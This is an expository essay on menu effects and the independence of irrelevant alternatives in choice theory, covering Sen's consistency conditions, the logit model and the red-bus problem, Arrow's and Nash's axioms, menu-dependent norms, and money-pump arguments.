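# Menu effects and the independence of irrelevant alternatives: what choices reveal about preferences

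## What independence of irrelevant alternatives requires

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is a family of axioms in the theory of choice that share the idea that a choice between two options should not depend on which other options are available. Economists, psychologists and statisticians rely on some version of IIA in most of their methods for inferring people's preferences from their choices.

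The usual illustration is a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. In the version a reader posted under Bertram's blog entry *Morgenbesser anecdotes* (2004), Morgenbesser finishes dinner and asks the waitress what there is for dessert. She offers apple pie and blueberry pie, and he orders apple. A moment later she comes back and says there is cherry pie too. "In that case," he replies, "I'll have the blueberry pie."

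The joke depends on the listener's sense that cherry pie has no bearing on the choice between apple and blueberry. A menu is the set of options from which a person chooses on one occasion, so Morgenbesser faced the menu {apple, blueberry} and then the menu {apple, blueberry, cherry}. A menu effect is a change in how someone chooses among given options when other options join or leave the menu. Morgenbesser shows a menu effect because his choice between apple and blueberry changes when cherry becomes available, even though he does not order cherry.

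### Definite choices

Let X be a finite set of all the options. A choice function C takes each non-empty menu A drawn from X and returns a non-empty subset of it, C(A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes C(A) as the options that a deliberating person has not ruled out. *Rational choice*, a philosophy paper, similarly describes it as the options she would be prepared to take when she must take exactly one. So C(A) can hold several options, and C({tea, coffee}) = {tea, coffee} means that either would do. As Dean points out in *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, this format leaves out the order in which the options appear, the time the person has to think, and the reference point from which she starts.

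The version of IIA for choice functions is contraction consistency, which the economist Amartya Sen labelled property α:

If x ∈ B ⊆ A and x ∈ C(A), then x ∈ C(B).

The axiom requires that a person who would choose an option from a menu would also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it. Morgenbesser violates it because he chooses blueberry from the three-pie menu but not from the two-pie menu, which also includes it. He sees the two-pie menu first, but the axiom applies whichever menu comes first.

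Sen's property β concerns ties, and works in the opposite direction:

If B ⊆ A and x, y ∈ C(B), then x ∈ C(A) exactly when y ∈ C(A).

In the Encyclopedia's example, a group of friends looking for dinner on foot would be happy with restaurant X or restaurant Y. They then find that they have a car, which brings two more restaurants within reach. Property β requires that if X is still among their choices, Y is too. The new restaurants may displace both X and Y or neither, but not just one of them. Morgenbesser satisfies β trivially, since his choices never involve a tie.

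Choices can easily satisfy α and fail β. Suppose someone cannot rank a job in Lisbon against a job in Oslo and would accept either. She then receives a third offer, the Lisbon job at a slightly higher salary. She rejects the first Lisbon offer because the new one is better, but she still cannot rank Lisbon against Oslo. From the longer menu she would accept Oslo but not the original Lisbon job, so β fails. α holds because anything she would choose from the longer menu she would also choose from any shorter menu that contains it. *The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference*, a supplementary entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how philosophers use this device, which they call the small improvement argument. If she had been indifferent between the original two jobs, the raise would have made her prefer Lisbon. It did not, which is evidence that she had no ranking of the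 two jobs at all.

The third condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), which is the one that economics students usually meet first:

If x and y are both in A and both in B, and x ∈ C(A) and y ∈ C(B), then x ∈ C(B).

Under WARP, if she chooses x when y is available, then she never chooses y from a menu containing x without also choosing x. Sen proved in 1971 that WARP is equivalent to α and β together. To see that α and β imply WARP, suppose x ∈ C(A) and y ∈ C(B), where both menus contain x and y. By α, both options belong to C({x, y}). Since {x, y} lies inside B and y ∈ C(B), β gives x ∈ C(B). For the converse, assume WARP and let B be a smaller menu inside A. To prove α, suppose x ∈ C(A) and x is in B, and let y be an option chosen from B. Since y is also in A, WARP gives x ∈ C(B). To prove β, suppose x and y are both chosen from B and y ∈ C(A). WARP then gives x ∈ C(A).

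These conditions matter because of what they are jointly equivalent to. Schenone (2023) calls the result foundational and credits it to Kenneth Arrow (1959) and Sen (1971). Suppose that an observer knows C(A) for every menu drawn from a finite X. Then C satisfies α and β if and only if there is a ranking ≽ ("at least as good as") such that

C(A) = {x ∈ A : x ≽ y for every y ∈ A} for every menu A,

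where ≽ is complete, meaning that it compares every pair of options, and transitive, meaning that x ≽ y and y ≽ z together give x ≽ z. Someone whose choices pass both tests behaves exactly as if she carried one fixed ranking from menu to menu and always took whatever stood highest on it.

One half of the proof is immediate. An option that ranks highest in a large menu also ranks highest in any smaller menu containing it, and an added option that ranks above one of two equally ranked options also ranks above the other. For the harder half, Dean builds the ranking from two-option menus by letting x ≽ y mean that x ∈ C({x, y}). The ranking is complete because the chooser picks something from every pair. To check transitivity, suppose x ≽ y and y ≽ z, and consider the menu {x, y, z}.

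- If she chooses x there, α gives x ∈ C({x, z}), which is what transitivity needs.
- If she chooses y there, α gives y ∈ C({x, y}). But x is in C({x, y}) as well, so the two are tied, and β puts x in C({x, y, z}). That returns the argument to the first case.
- If she chooses z there, the same step applied to y and z shows that she also chooses y, and the second case takes over.

We must still show that, from any larger menu A, she chooses exactly the options that rank at least as high as every option in A. If x ∈ C(A), then α gives x ≽ y for every y in A. Conversely, suppose x ≽ y for every y in A, and take any y that she chooses from A. By α and the definition of ≽, she chooses both x and y from {x, y}, so β puts x in C(A).

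When a person always chooses exactly one option, β holds automatically, and α (contraction consistency) alone is equivalent to having a single fixed ranking without ties. This is the case closest to ordinary life, where people leave the shop with one item. No single ranking fits Morgenbesser's orders, since it would have to put apple above blueberry and blueberry above apple. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, explain choices of this kind with several rankings instead of one. Two are enough for Morgenbesser, one for short dessert lists and one for long ones. A separate ranking for every menu would explain any behaviour, so the explanation is useful only when the number of rankings is small.

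When the aim is to learn someone's preferences, the theorem is limited because it gives only the order of her options, not how much more she likes one than another. Dean's imaginary snacker chooses Jaffa Cakes over Kit Kats and Kit Kats over Lays crisps. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit her choices, and so do 100,000, −1 and −2. Any numbers in the right order fit, so no amount of such data could establish that she likes Kit Kats twice as much as crisps.

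The other limit is that the observer needs her choices from all the two-option and three-option menus. Suppose he has seen only pairs, and she took x over y, y over z, and z over x. These choices satisfy WARP, because no two of the menus share two options, but no transitive ranking fits them. Her choice from {x, y, z} would reveal the inconsistency, since whatever she took there would violate α. When menus like that are missing, economists use the strong axiom of revealed preference, which extends WARP to chains: if she chooses x when y is available and y when z is available, she never chooses z from a menu containing x unless she chooses x as well. Junnan He objects that two-option and three-option budgets are not observable in real life, and derives the equivalence of several classic consistency conditions from assumptions about which larger menus the observer sees.

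### Choice probabilities

Real data seldom look like a choice function. The same person may choose tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday from the same menu, and most data sets pool many people who each chose once. Applied work therefore replaces C(A) with P(x, A), the probability of choosing x from menu A, and the axioms have to be restated in terms of these probabilities.

The workhorse is the logit model, in which each option has a utility u(x) and

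P(x, A) = exp(u(x)) / Σ exp(u(y)), summing over every y in A.

Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, derives the formula above from a model of noisy maximisation. Each option's utility on a given occasion is its baseline u(x) plus a random disturbance, and the person takes the option with the highest total. The derivation assumes that the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, which arises as the limit for the largest of many random draws). With the noise scaled to one, the probability density for x having the highest total, at the value t, is the density of x's total at t times the probability that every other total falls below t. This product is exp(u(x)) · e^(−t) · exp(−S e^(−t)), where S is the sum of exp(u(y)) over the menu, and integrating it over t gives exp(u(x))/S. More noise makes the probabilities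 more equal, and less noise brings them closer to the definite choices of the previous section.

Now take any two options and divide. The sum S is the same for both, so it cancels:

P(x, A) / P(y, A) = exp(u(x) − u(y)).

The right-hand side depends on x and y but not on the menu, so the ratio of two options' probabilities is the same in every menu that contains both. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed this constant-ratio rule in 1959. The converse also holds. If every option has positive probability and the ratios are constant, a logit model with one fixed utility per option reproduces the probabilities on every menu. One such utility function is u(x) = log[P(x, X)/P(r, X)], where r is any fixed option.

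The rule is convenient. Unlike definite choices, the ratios show how far apart two options are. Odds of three to one put them about 1.1 units apart, with the amount of noise as the unit. An analyst who knows the probabilities for one large menu can compute those for every smaller menu by removing options and rescaling the rest to sum to one. To add an option, she needs only its odds against an existing one. The two-option case is the Bradley–Terry model. AI developers use it to train reward models, which score an AI's outputs by how much people are expected to prefer them.

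The convenience comes from a strong assumption. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, applies the model to elections with a run-off. Suppose the first round goes 40% to Left, 35% to Right and 25% to Other, and only Left and Right go through. If the constant-ratio rule holds for the electorate, Left must win the run-off by 40 to 35, or about 53% to 47%, and Other's supporters must have divided between the two in the same proportion. That could be true, but it probably isn't if Other is a splinter party from the left, and the analyst couldn't have known from the first-round figures. Betancourt stresses that observations from a single menu carry no information about how choices shift between menus.

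A weaker condition asks for much less. Regularity requires only that adding an option never raises the probability of an existing one:

If x ∈ B ⊆ A, then P(x, A) ≤ P(x, B).

The constant-ratio rule implies regularity. In the logit formula, a new option adds a positive term to the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged, so the probability of every old option falls. Regularity is also the probabilistic counterpart of contraction consistency. When all probabilities are zero or one, the two conditions are equivalent, since both require that an option certain to be chosen from a large menu also be certain to be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. Morgenbesser's blueberry pie goes from probability zero to probability one when cherry is added, which is the largest possible violation of regularity.

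### The red bus and the blue bus

Choices can satisfy regularity without following the constant-ratio rule, and many sensible choices do. The economist Gérard Debreu identified the problem in 1960, a year after Luce published. His example used a Debussy quartet and two performances of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. Later writers used the morning commute instead.

Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* describes a choice between a car and a bus that take equally long, so the logit model gives each a probability of one half. The bus company then paints some of its buses red and leaves the others blue, and the analyst enters them as two options. The travel times have not changed, so all three options have the same utility and the model gives each a probability of one third. The predicted number of drivers therefore falls by a third, although only the color of some buses has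 changed.

Nobody expects that to happen. If commuters don't care about a bus's colour, the drivers will keep driving and the bus passengers will split between the two colours.

| | Car | Blue bus | Red bus | Car to blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car and blue bus only | 50% | 50% | – | 1 to 1 |
| All three, as commuters would behave | 50% | 25% | 25% | 2 to 1 |
| All three, in the logit model | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 1 to 1 |

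The error grows with the number of bus colours. With nine, the model predicts that only a tenth of commuters would drive. The model also errs when an option is removed. If an analyst starts from the true 50/25/25 split and uses the model to predict what happens when the red buses stop running, the result is two thirds driving and one third on the blue bus, which means that two thirds of the red bus's passengers would switch to driving. Betancourt fairly adds that if the red buses were extra buses, which shortened the wait or freed up seats, some drivers might well switch. The example counts against the constant-ratio rule only when the new option duplicates one already on the menu.

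The pattern in the second row of the table can arise without anyone behaving inconsistently. Suppose that half of the commuters rank the car first, a quarter rank blue, then red, then car, and a quarter rank red, then blue, then car. Each of them has a complete, transitive ranking and follows it on every menu, so each satisfies contraction consistency. When only the car and the blue bus are available, the last quarter take the blue bus and the split is 50/50. When the red bus arrives, they switch to it, and the odds of car against blue bus go from even to two to one. The population now violates the constant-ratio rule, although no one's preferences have changed. The ratio changed because the commuters who prefer the red bus left the group it describes, and all of them had been taking the blue bus.

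Regularity still holds, as it would in any such mixture. When everyone has a fixed strict ranking, P(x, A) is the share of people who rank x above everything else in A. Adding options to the menu can only remove people from that group, because x then has more options to beat. The same argument applies to one person whose ranking varies. A commuter who prefers driving on half of her mornings, and always follows that morning's ranking, produces the same percentages over a year.

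Even if every individual obeys the constant-ratio rule, the population as a whole may not. Betancourt notes that averages over logit models typically break the rule. In an invented example, half of the population chooses car, blue bus and red bus with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and the other half with probabilities of 10%, 45% and 45%. Each group follows the logit model exactly. Over the whole population, the car's share is 45% and the blue bus's is 27.5%, a ratio of 1.64 to 1. If the red bus is removed and the probabilities are rescaled within each group, the shares become about 54% and 46%, a ratio of 1.15 to 1. An analyst who saw only the totals would record a violation of IIA.

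In pooled data, a failure of the constant-ratio rule is weak evidence about anyone's rationality, but a failure of regularity is much stronger evidence. If each person in a population has a fixed ranking, adding an option to the menu cannot raise the share who choose an existing option. So if that share rises when the same population, or a fair sample of it, faces the larger menu, somebody's choice between existing options must have depended on the menu. This is why psychologists took such interest in decoys, options that hardly anyone chooses but that shift choice among the rest.

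Total choice shares can satisfy both regularity and the constant-ratio rule even when every individual violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose half of a restaurant's diners switch from apple to blueberry pie when they hear that cherry is available, and the other half switch from blueberry to apple. The totals stay at 50/50, although every diner has switched between apple and blueberry in response to cherry, as Morgenbesser did.

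For the practical problem, Betancourt suggests either keeping near-duplicates off the menu or using a model without the constant-ratio property, which most choice models lack anyway. The usual first step is the nested logit model, which allows the random disturbances of similar options to be correlated, so that someone who finds the blue bus more appealing than usual one morning tends to find the red bus more appealing too.

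### Arrow, Nash, and von Neumann and Morgenstern

Two other well-known conditions are also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and a third has a confusingly similar name. The pie story has added to the confusion. Michael Otsuka, the reader who posted it under Bertram's entry, offered it as an illustration of Arrow's principle, then posted three corrections to his account of what that principle implies.

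Arrow's condition applies to any procedure, such as a voting rule, that turns many people's rankings into one ranking for the group. It requires the group's ranking of x against y to depend only on how the individuals rank x against y. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that with three or more candidates, no procedure that works for every possible set of ballots can satisfy this condition, respect unanimous preferences, always give a complete and transitive ranking, and avoid making one voter a dictator. Arrow's condition concerns what happens when voters' rankings change but the candidates stay the same, whereas contraction consistency concerns what the same chooser picks from different menus.

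Either condition can hold without the other. The Borda count awards two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. If three voters rank x, y, z and two rank y, z, x, then y beats x by 7 points to 6. If the two then change their ballots to y, x, z, x wins by 8 to 7. This violates Arrow's condition, because the two still prefer y to x and no candidate has entered or left. But each set of ballots produces an ordinary ranking, and a committee that always appointed the highest-ranked candidate still available would satisfy contraction consistency.

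Majority voting on pairs, by contrast, satisfies Arrow's condition, because the result for each pair depends only on how the voters rank that pair. But suppose three voters rank the candidates x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Majorities of two to one prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Whichever candidate the voters pick from all three, another candidate beats it in a pairwise vote, which violates contraction consistency.

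John Nash's condition applies to bargaining. Two parties face a set of possible agreements, each worth some amount of utility to each party, and a fallback that they get if talks fail. Nash required that if the solution for a large set of agreements also lies in a smaller set with the same fallback, it is the solution there too. This has the same form as contraction consistency, but it constrains a rule for settling a conflict between two people rather than the choices of one person with tastes. That opens it to an objection that doesn't arise in the pie story. Suppose two people are dividing $100, value money equally and get nothing if they disagree. Nash's solution is $50 each. If the first person's share is then capped at $50, the old solution is still possible, so Nash's rule keeps it. But one may reasonably feel that the first person's claim has weakened, since $50 was half of the most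 she could get and is now all of it. The rival solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 gives her only a third of the money.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom concerns lotteries. If a person prefers lottery p to lottery q, then for any third lottery r and any probability λ above zero, she must prefer a gamble that yields p with probability λ and r otherwise to one that yields q with probability λ and r otherwise. For example, someone who would rather visit Rome than Paris should prefer a coin flip between Rome and staying home to a coin flip between Paris and staying home. Staying home is irrelevant here in the sense that it is part of both gambles, rather than a further option she could pick.

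A person can therefore violate the lottery axiom without any menu effect. Someone who judges every gamble by its worst possible prize has a complete and transitive ranking, so she satisfies α and β on every menu. She prefers $10 for certain to $5 for certain, but she is indifferent when each comes with a 50% risk of getting nothing, which violates the axiom. According to *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, the axiom first appeared in print in 1950, in an article by Jacob Marschak and in Nash's "The Bargaining Problem". Nash's article also contains his condition on bargaining, so two of the axioms that readers now confuse appeared in the same few pages.

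## Reasonable choices that depend on the menu

Sometimes a new option gives a person a reason to change her choice, unlike the cherry pie in Morgenbesser's story. She then chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. This violates contraction consistency, but she can give a reason that most people would accept. In *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) trace the earliest examples they know of to a 1957 book by Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Sen added several more in the 1990s and drew a much broader conclusion from them.

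### Manners and position

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, describes a guest at a dinner table who can take the last apple in the fruit basket or take nothing. She would like the apple, but she decides to behave decently and takes nothing. Had there been two apples in the basket, she would have taken one. If x is taking nothing and y and z are the two apples, then

C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}.

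She turns down y when the menu is short and takes it when the menu is longer, just as Morgenbesser did with blueberry pie. But the second apple matters to her even though she doesn't eat it, because it lets her take the first without depriving anyone.

Sen's cake example works in the same way. A guest likes cake but thinks it greedy to take the largest slice on the plate. She takes the small slice when the only other is medium, and the medium slice when the plate also holds a large one. She avoids whichever slice is largest rather than any particular size, and adding a slice can change which one is largest.

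Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) describes a garden party where one chair is plainly the most comfortable. A guest would be delighted if the host led her to it, but she won't rush to it herself. An observer who inferred her preferences from the chair she chose would rank the most comfortable chair below one she likes less.

Luce and Raiffa give the example of an arbitrator who reasons like the critics of Nash's bargaining condition. He compares what each party gets with the most that party could have got from any available agreement. If a cap on the first party's gains means that only the other party would fall short of that maximum under the old settlement, he changes the settlement, even though the old one is still available.

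Bhattacharyya and colleagues say that these people use menu-dependent criteria. Their standards ("not the last one", "not the largest", "an equal sacrifice from the best possible result") cannot be stated without mentioning the other options.

### Information carried by the menu

A waiter in an unfamiliar restaurant offers Luce and Raiffa's diner steak or fish, and he orders fish. The waiter comes back and apologises for not mentioning that frog's legs and fried snails are also available. The diner changes his order to steak.

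The diner doesn't want frog's legs or snails, but in his experience only good restaurants serve them, and a bad restaurant would ruin a steak. Seeing them on the menu can therefore change his order without changing his tastes. Suppose a good steak is worth 10 to him, a ruined steak 0, and the fish 6 in any restaurant. If he first thinks there is a 40% chance that the kitchen is good, steak is worth 4 on average and he orders fish. If seeing frog's legs on the menu raises that chance to 90%, steak is worth 9 on average and he orders steak.

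In Sen's example, a person accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain her behaviour by separating the things she can choose from the consequences she cares about. She prefers tea in a house without cocaine to staying at home, and staying at home to tea in a house where people take cocaine. When the invitation mentions only tea, it could be either kind of house, and she considers the risk worth taking. The offer of cocaine rules out the better possibility, so she stays at home. Sen calls this the "epistemic value" of a menu.

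An observer could distinguish these cases from the dinner guest's by removing the extra option. If the waiter came back again to say that the frog's legs and snails had sold out, the diner would keep his steak, because he would still think that the kitchen was good. But if another guest took the second apple before the basket reached Sen's guest, she would go back to taking nothing. Removing the option reverses its effect on what manners allow, but the diner still remembers what he learned from it. In the terms of Bhattacharyya and colleagues, the diner's criterion, the quality of the food, doesn't depend on the menu, although his information about that quality does.

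A post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, has an example with no restaurant or host to learn about. In *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* the options are free bets:

- A wins £10 if 1 + 1 = 2.
- B wins £30 if the smallest prime factor of 1019489 ends in the digit 1.
- C wins £20 if 1019489 = 71 × 83 × 173.

Suppose first that only A and B are on offer. Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and in the long run the primes divide equally among those endings. If 1019489 is itself prime, its smallest prime factor ends in 9 and B loses. The poster therefore puts B's chance at slightly under a quarter, which makes it worth less than £7.50 on average, and takes A. (The chance is really lower than that. The smallest prime factor of a number is often 3 or 7, and no prime below 11 ends in 1. The correction only strengthens the case for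 A.)

Then C is added to the menu. People rarely write out a factorisation that specific unless it is correct, so the poster thinks it is more likely than not to be correct. If it is, the smallest factor is 71, and B wins too.

| | Average value with A and B on offer | Average value with C on offer as well |
|---|---|---|
| A | £10 | £10 |
| B | under £7.50 | over £15 |
| C | – | over £10 |

B is now better than A, as it would be at any chance above one in three. It is also better than C, because it wins whenever C wins and pays £10 more. So the poster chooses A from {A, B} but B from {A, B, C}. Adding C changes the choice even though nobody who understood the bets would take it. A reader can confirm by hand that 71 × 83 = 5,893 and 5,893 × 173 = 1,019,489.

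Unlike the diner, who learned a fact about the restaurant, the bettor learns only something that already followed from the number itself. A person who could factorise seven-digit numbers at a glance would have taken B from both menus. So this menu effect arises because everybody's ability to calculate is limited. An account of rationality for beings who see every logical consequence of what they know could rule it out, but that account wouldn't require an ordinary person to choose differently.

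### The meaning of refusing an option

Some acts are defined partly by what the person turns down. In Sen's example, a person who goes without food is fasting if she could have eaten, but starving if there was none. Suppose a woman can have a full meal, a snack or nothing, and chooses nothing as a fast. If the full meal is no longer available, going without is not much of a sacrifice, and she may choose the snack, rejecting on the shorter menu the option she took from the longer one.

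Sen also imagines choosing to read *The Times* when he could have read any newspaper or none. If the government banned every other paper, he might prefer to read none. The ban would not change the articles in *The Times* or what he knows about them, but it would turn reading the paper from an expression of his own taste into an act of compliance. Leaving a stranger's money alone may similarly mean more to a person who could have taken it, a possibility that bears on experiments about giving.

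### Sen's argument against internal consistency

Contraction consistency, WARP and their relatives all have the same form. If a person chooses certain options from certain menus, then she must, or must not, choose certain options from other menus. Sen calls them conditions of internal consistency because they mention only her choices. He argues that the idea behind them is confused. His argument has four steps:

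1. Two statements can contradict each other, but two acts of choice cannot. Taking nothing on Monday and an apple on Tuesday are just two events. They can conflict only if they express something that can conflict, such as the judgements that nothing is better than an apple and that an apple is better than nothing.
2. What a choice expresses depends on what the person is trying to do. She may be trying to get the food she likes best, to observe a rule of good behaviour or to avoid a bad restaurant.
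3. The same pair of choices can serve one aim perfectly and defeat another. Taking x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z} suits the polite guest. It would make no sense for someone who cared only about how much fruit she ate.
4. The choices alone therefore do not settle whether she has been inconsistent. To settle that, an observer has to bring in something external to them, such as her objectives, values or norms.

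Therefore, no condition stated only in terms of choices can be a requirement of rationality for every chooser. But once we know the guest's norm, we can tell whether her choices fit it. They don't if, for instance, she leaves the last apple out of politeness and then takes the last pear.

Sen's most ambitious step is to generalize from the examples to all internal conditions. The apple and cake examples refute contraction consistency, and therefore WARP. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that their versions of the examples also violate a weaker condition, which forbids only the outright reversal of a strict choice when the menu grows. Still, there could be some very weak condition that no sensible person would ever break. Sen's conclusion follows if every possible aim counts, since someone might aim at exactly the pattern that a condition prohibits. If only reasonable aims count, each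 condition needs its own counterexample. But a critic who counts only reasonable aims is already relying on a judgement about something other than choice.

Economists use these axioms both as requirements of rationality and as hypotheses about behaviour, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues note. Sen's argument challenges only the first use. The hypothesis that people's choices satisfy contraction consistency can be testable, and sometimes true, even if rationality doesn't require them to.

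### Redescribing the options

Most defenders of the axiom agree that the polite guest is reasonable but deny that she violates it. "An apple" is a poor description of what she turned down, because she also cares whether it is the last one. On the short menu she could take the last apple or nothing, and on the long one she could take an apple while leaving another behind. If she prefers an apple that isn't the last one to taking nothing, and taking nothing to taking the last apple, then she chooses her highest-ranked option from both menus. The same argument applies to the diner and the invited guest if their options are described as "steak from a kitchen of unknown quality" and "tea with someone who keeps cocaine".

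But redescribing the options can explain away any violation of contraction consistency. Morgenbesser could claim that blueberry pie when cherry is available is a different dessert from blueberry pie when cherry isn't. The most extreme redescription labels each option with its whole menu, so that x from menu A becomes the pair (x, A). Contraction consistency restricts a person's choices only when one option appears on two menus, and (x, A) appears only on A, so every possible pattern of choice satisfies it. Sen discussed this notation and observed that the condition imposes no restriction under it.

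Options can be described in many ways that fall between the original descriptions and the fully labelled ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues introduce a relation that holds between (x, A) and (x, B) when choosing x from A is the same as choosing x from B in every respect that the person's criterion picks out. An observer treats such pairs as one option and all others as different. For the guest, the relevant respect is whether the apple is the last. An apple from a basket of two and an apple from a basket of five then count as the same option, and the axiom again rules out some choices: if she takes an apple when there are five, she must not choose nothing over an apple when there are two. The observer gets the original axiom back if he treats each x as the same option on every menu, and the empty one if he treats it as a different option on each.

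Bossert and Suzumura leave the options as they are and add the norm separately. They write a norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that the norm forbids choosing from it. A person's choices are rational relative to the norm if some ranking places what she takes from each menu at least as high as everything else the norm permits there. For the dinner guest, the list has one entry, which forbids y on the menu {x, y}. For the cake, it forbids the largest slice on every plate, and a preference for more cake explains the rest. This approach has an advantage over redescription for learning what someone likes, because it separates her taste for apples from her manners. But the framework doesn't allow her to choose a forbidden option, and a hungry enough guest might take the last apple anyway.

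Explaining choices by norms can also be empty, because an observer who writes the norm after seeing the choices can forbid everything the person left on each menu. Whatever she took is then trivially the best of what remains. Bossert and Suzumura's framework can express almost any norm, though they say they don't recommend every such norm. The explanation has content only when there is independent evidence for the norm, such as how other guests behave or what the person says beforehand.

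John Broome, a philosopher and economist, proposed a general limit on redescription in *Weighing Goods* (1991). An observer should treat two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Where there is no such difference, a rational person must be indifferent, which Broome calls a rational requirement of indifference. It can be rational to prefer taking an apple that leaves one for the next guest to taking the last one, so these count as different outcomes. The availability of cherry pie makes no such difference to a slice of blueberry, so a rational person must be indifferent between blueberry with cherry available and blueberry without it. These count as the same outcome, so Morgenbesser still violates the axiom.

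Broome gives the example of Maurice, who chooses between two options at a time. He picks Rome over a mountaineering trip because mountains frighten him, and staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. Yet he picks mountaineering over staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. These choices form a cycle, so no ranking of three options fits them. But Maurice may say that there are four outcomes, since staying at home after turning down mountaineering is worse than staying at home when it was not offered. His ranking, from best to worst, is then home without having refused mountaineering, Rome, mountaineering, and home after refusing it. On Broome's principle, whether this defence works depends on whether it is rational to care about having been a coward.

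This ranking commits Maurice to preferring one way of staying at home to the other, but no menu can offer him both, because he cannot choose whether he was offered a mountaineering trip. So even when the redescribed axiom has content, part of that content concerns preferences that no choice between those outcomes could reveal.

Broome acknowledges that his limit has a drawback, because it relies on a theory of what people may rationally care about. Followers of David Hume, who held that reason cannot condemn a preference in itself, have no such theory. They could count two outcomes as different whenever the person in fact prefers one to the other. But if the only evidence of that preference is the choice that needs explaining, Morgenbesser's choice again can't be faulted as inconsistent.

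Bhattacharyya and colleagues develop their own method of redescription but conclude that Sen's main argument still holds. That seems right, because an observer must know what the person is trying to do in order to know which differences between menus matter, as Sen said. Redescription preserves the axiom as a claim about preferences over fully described outcomes, but an observer who has only a list of menus and choices still cannot tell whether someone has violated it.

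### Exploitation

Some defenders hope to show that menu-dependent choice is irrational, without first settling what people may care about, by arguing that it costs money. They use the money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive when offered but together leave a person poorer and otherwise back where she began. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a professor who prefers job contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dean charges a fee for each exchange, and by the time the professor has her first contract back yet again, she has lost $60. Gustafsson holds that such arguments can demonstrate that a supposed requirement of rationality is genuine.

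The professor's dean needs only to offer one exchange after another. Against someone who picks a from {a, b} and b from {a, b, c}, a dealer must also control the menu:

1. She starts with a, and b is the only alternative.
2. The dealer makes c available. She now prefers b, so she pays $1 to exchange a for b.
3. The dealer withdraws c. With only a and b available she prefers a, so she pays $1 to change back.

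She has a again and is $2 poorer, and the dealer can bring c back and start over. The argument assumes that she would still make the same choices if she had to pay a small fee. It also makes more doubtful assumptions about her foresight and how her options are described.

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, another forum post, objects that the victim of the standard pump acts as if each choice were her last. A person with foresight could see where the whole sequence led and decline the first trade. Philosophers had already raised versions of this reply. Frederic Schick (1986) suggested that the victim would catch on and stop trading, and Edward McClennen (1990) that she could resolve in advance to avoid any series of trades that would exploit her. Gustafsson answered in 2013 that the money pump argument against cyclic preferences does not need the feature these replies attack.

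Even a menu-dependent chooser who foresees her later choices can lose money. Suppose options a, b and c are all open today, and she can take c now, pay $1 to secure b now, or wait until tomorrow and choose between a and b for free. Today, with c on the menu, she wants b. But she foresees that tomorrow, with c gone, she would choose a. So she pays $1 for b, which she could have had for free by waiting and choosing it tomorrow. She would avoid the loss if she were willing to stick tomorrow to the choice she favours today. The argument against menu-dependent choice therefore needs the premise that a rational person ignores options that are no longer available. Someone who, like McClennen, thinks it rational to carry out a good plan will reject that premise.

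The assumption about description is harder to defend. The trades form a loop only if adding and removing c changes nothing that the person has reason to care about. Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention a customer who chooses cold salad in warm weather and hot soup in cold weather. A waiter who controlled the weather could charge her for each change of order until she ran out of money, but her preferences would still be sensible. Similarly, if the guest at the cake plate is embarrassed to hold the largest slice, a host who keeps adding and removing a larger one is making her pay for relief from a situation that the host created.

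The diner would not complete even one cycle of trades. He would pay to switch from fish to steak, and would be right to, but he would not pay to switch back if the frog's legs were withdrawn. *Money pumping*, a third forum post, distinguishes strong pumps, which return the victim to exactly the same set-up and can restart at once, from weak ones, which take money only once for each set-up. Menu effects that come from information cannot drive a strong pump, because the person does not forget what she has learned.

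The exploitation argument therefore works best against people like Morgenbesser, who would have to admit that the third option gave them no reason to change their minds. If he is willing to pay for each switch, he is paying for nothing by his own standards. But the argument can't be used to identify such people, because it depends on assuming that a with c available and a without c are the same option to the person choosing. Broome and Sen's other critics were already arguing about whether they are.

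### People who have already seen every option

The discussion under *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* ended with a weaker axiom. One reader objected that new evidence had changed the bettor's preferences. The reader argued that after seeing C, the bettor would take B even from {A, B}, so the bettor's preferences at any fixed time obey the axiom. The poster replied that, in practice, every physical way of offering someone a menu gives her information, so a test that changes the menu also changes what she knows.

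They found some common ground in a version called IIA*, under which a person's preference between A and B must not depend on whether C is on offer, provided she has already considered all three. To test it, an experimenter would first show her every option and only then ask her to choose from menus drawn from that set. Under those conditions, the bettor takes B from both menus, the diner orders steak from both, and the person invited to tea stays at home whether or not the cocaine is still on offer.

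The restriction is hard to meet fully. The participants conceded that nobody can process all possible information in a finite time. A bettor who has read the third bet but has not yet done the multiplication may change her mind later, even if the menu stays the same. Removing an option can also give the chooser new information. If the waiter explains that a health inspector has just stopped the kitchen from serving frog's legs, the diner might reasonably go back to fish.

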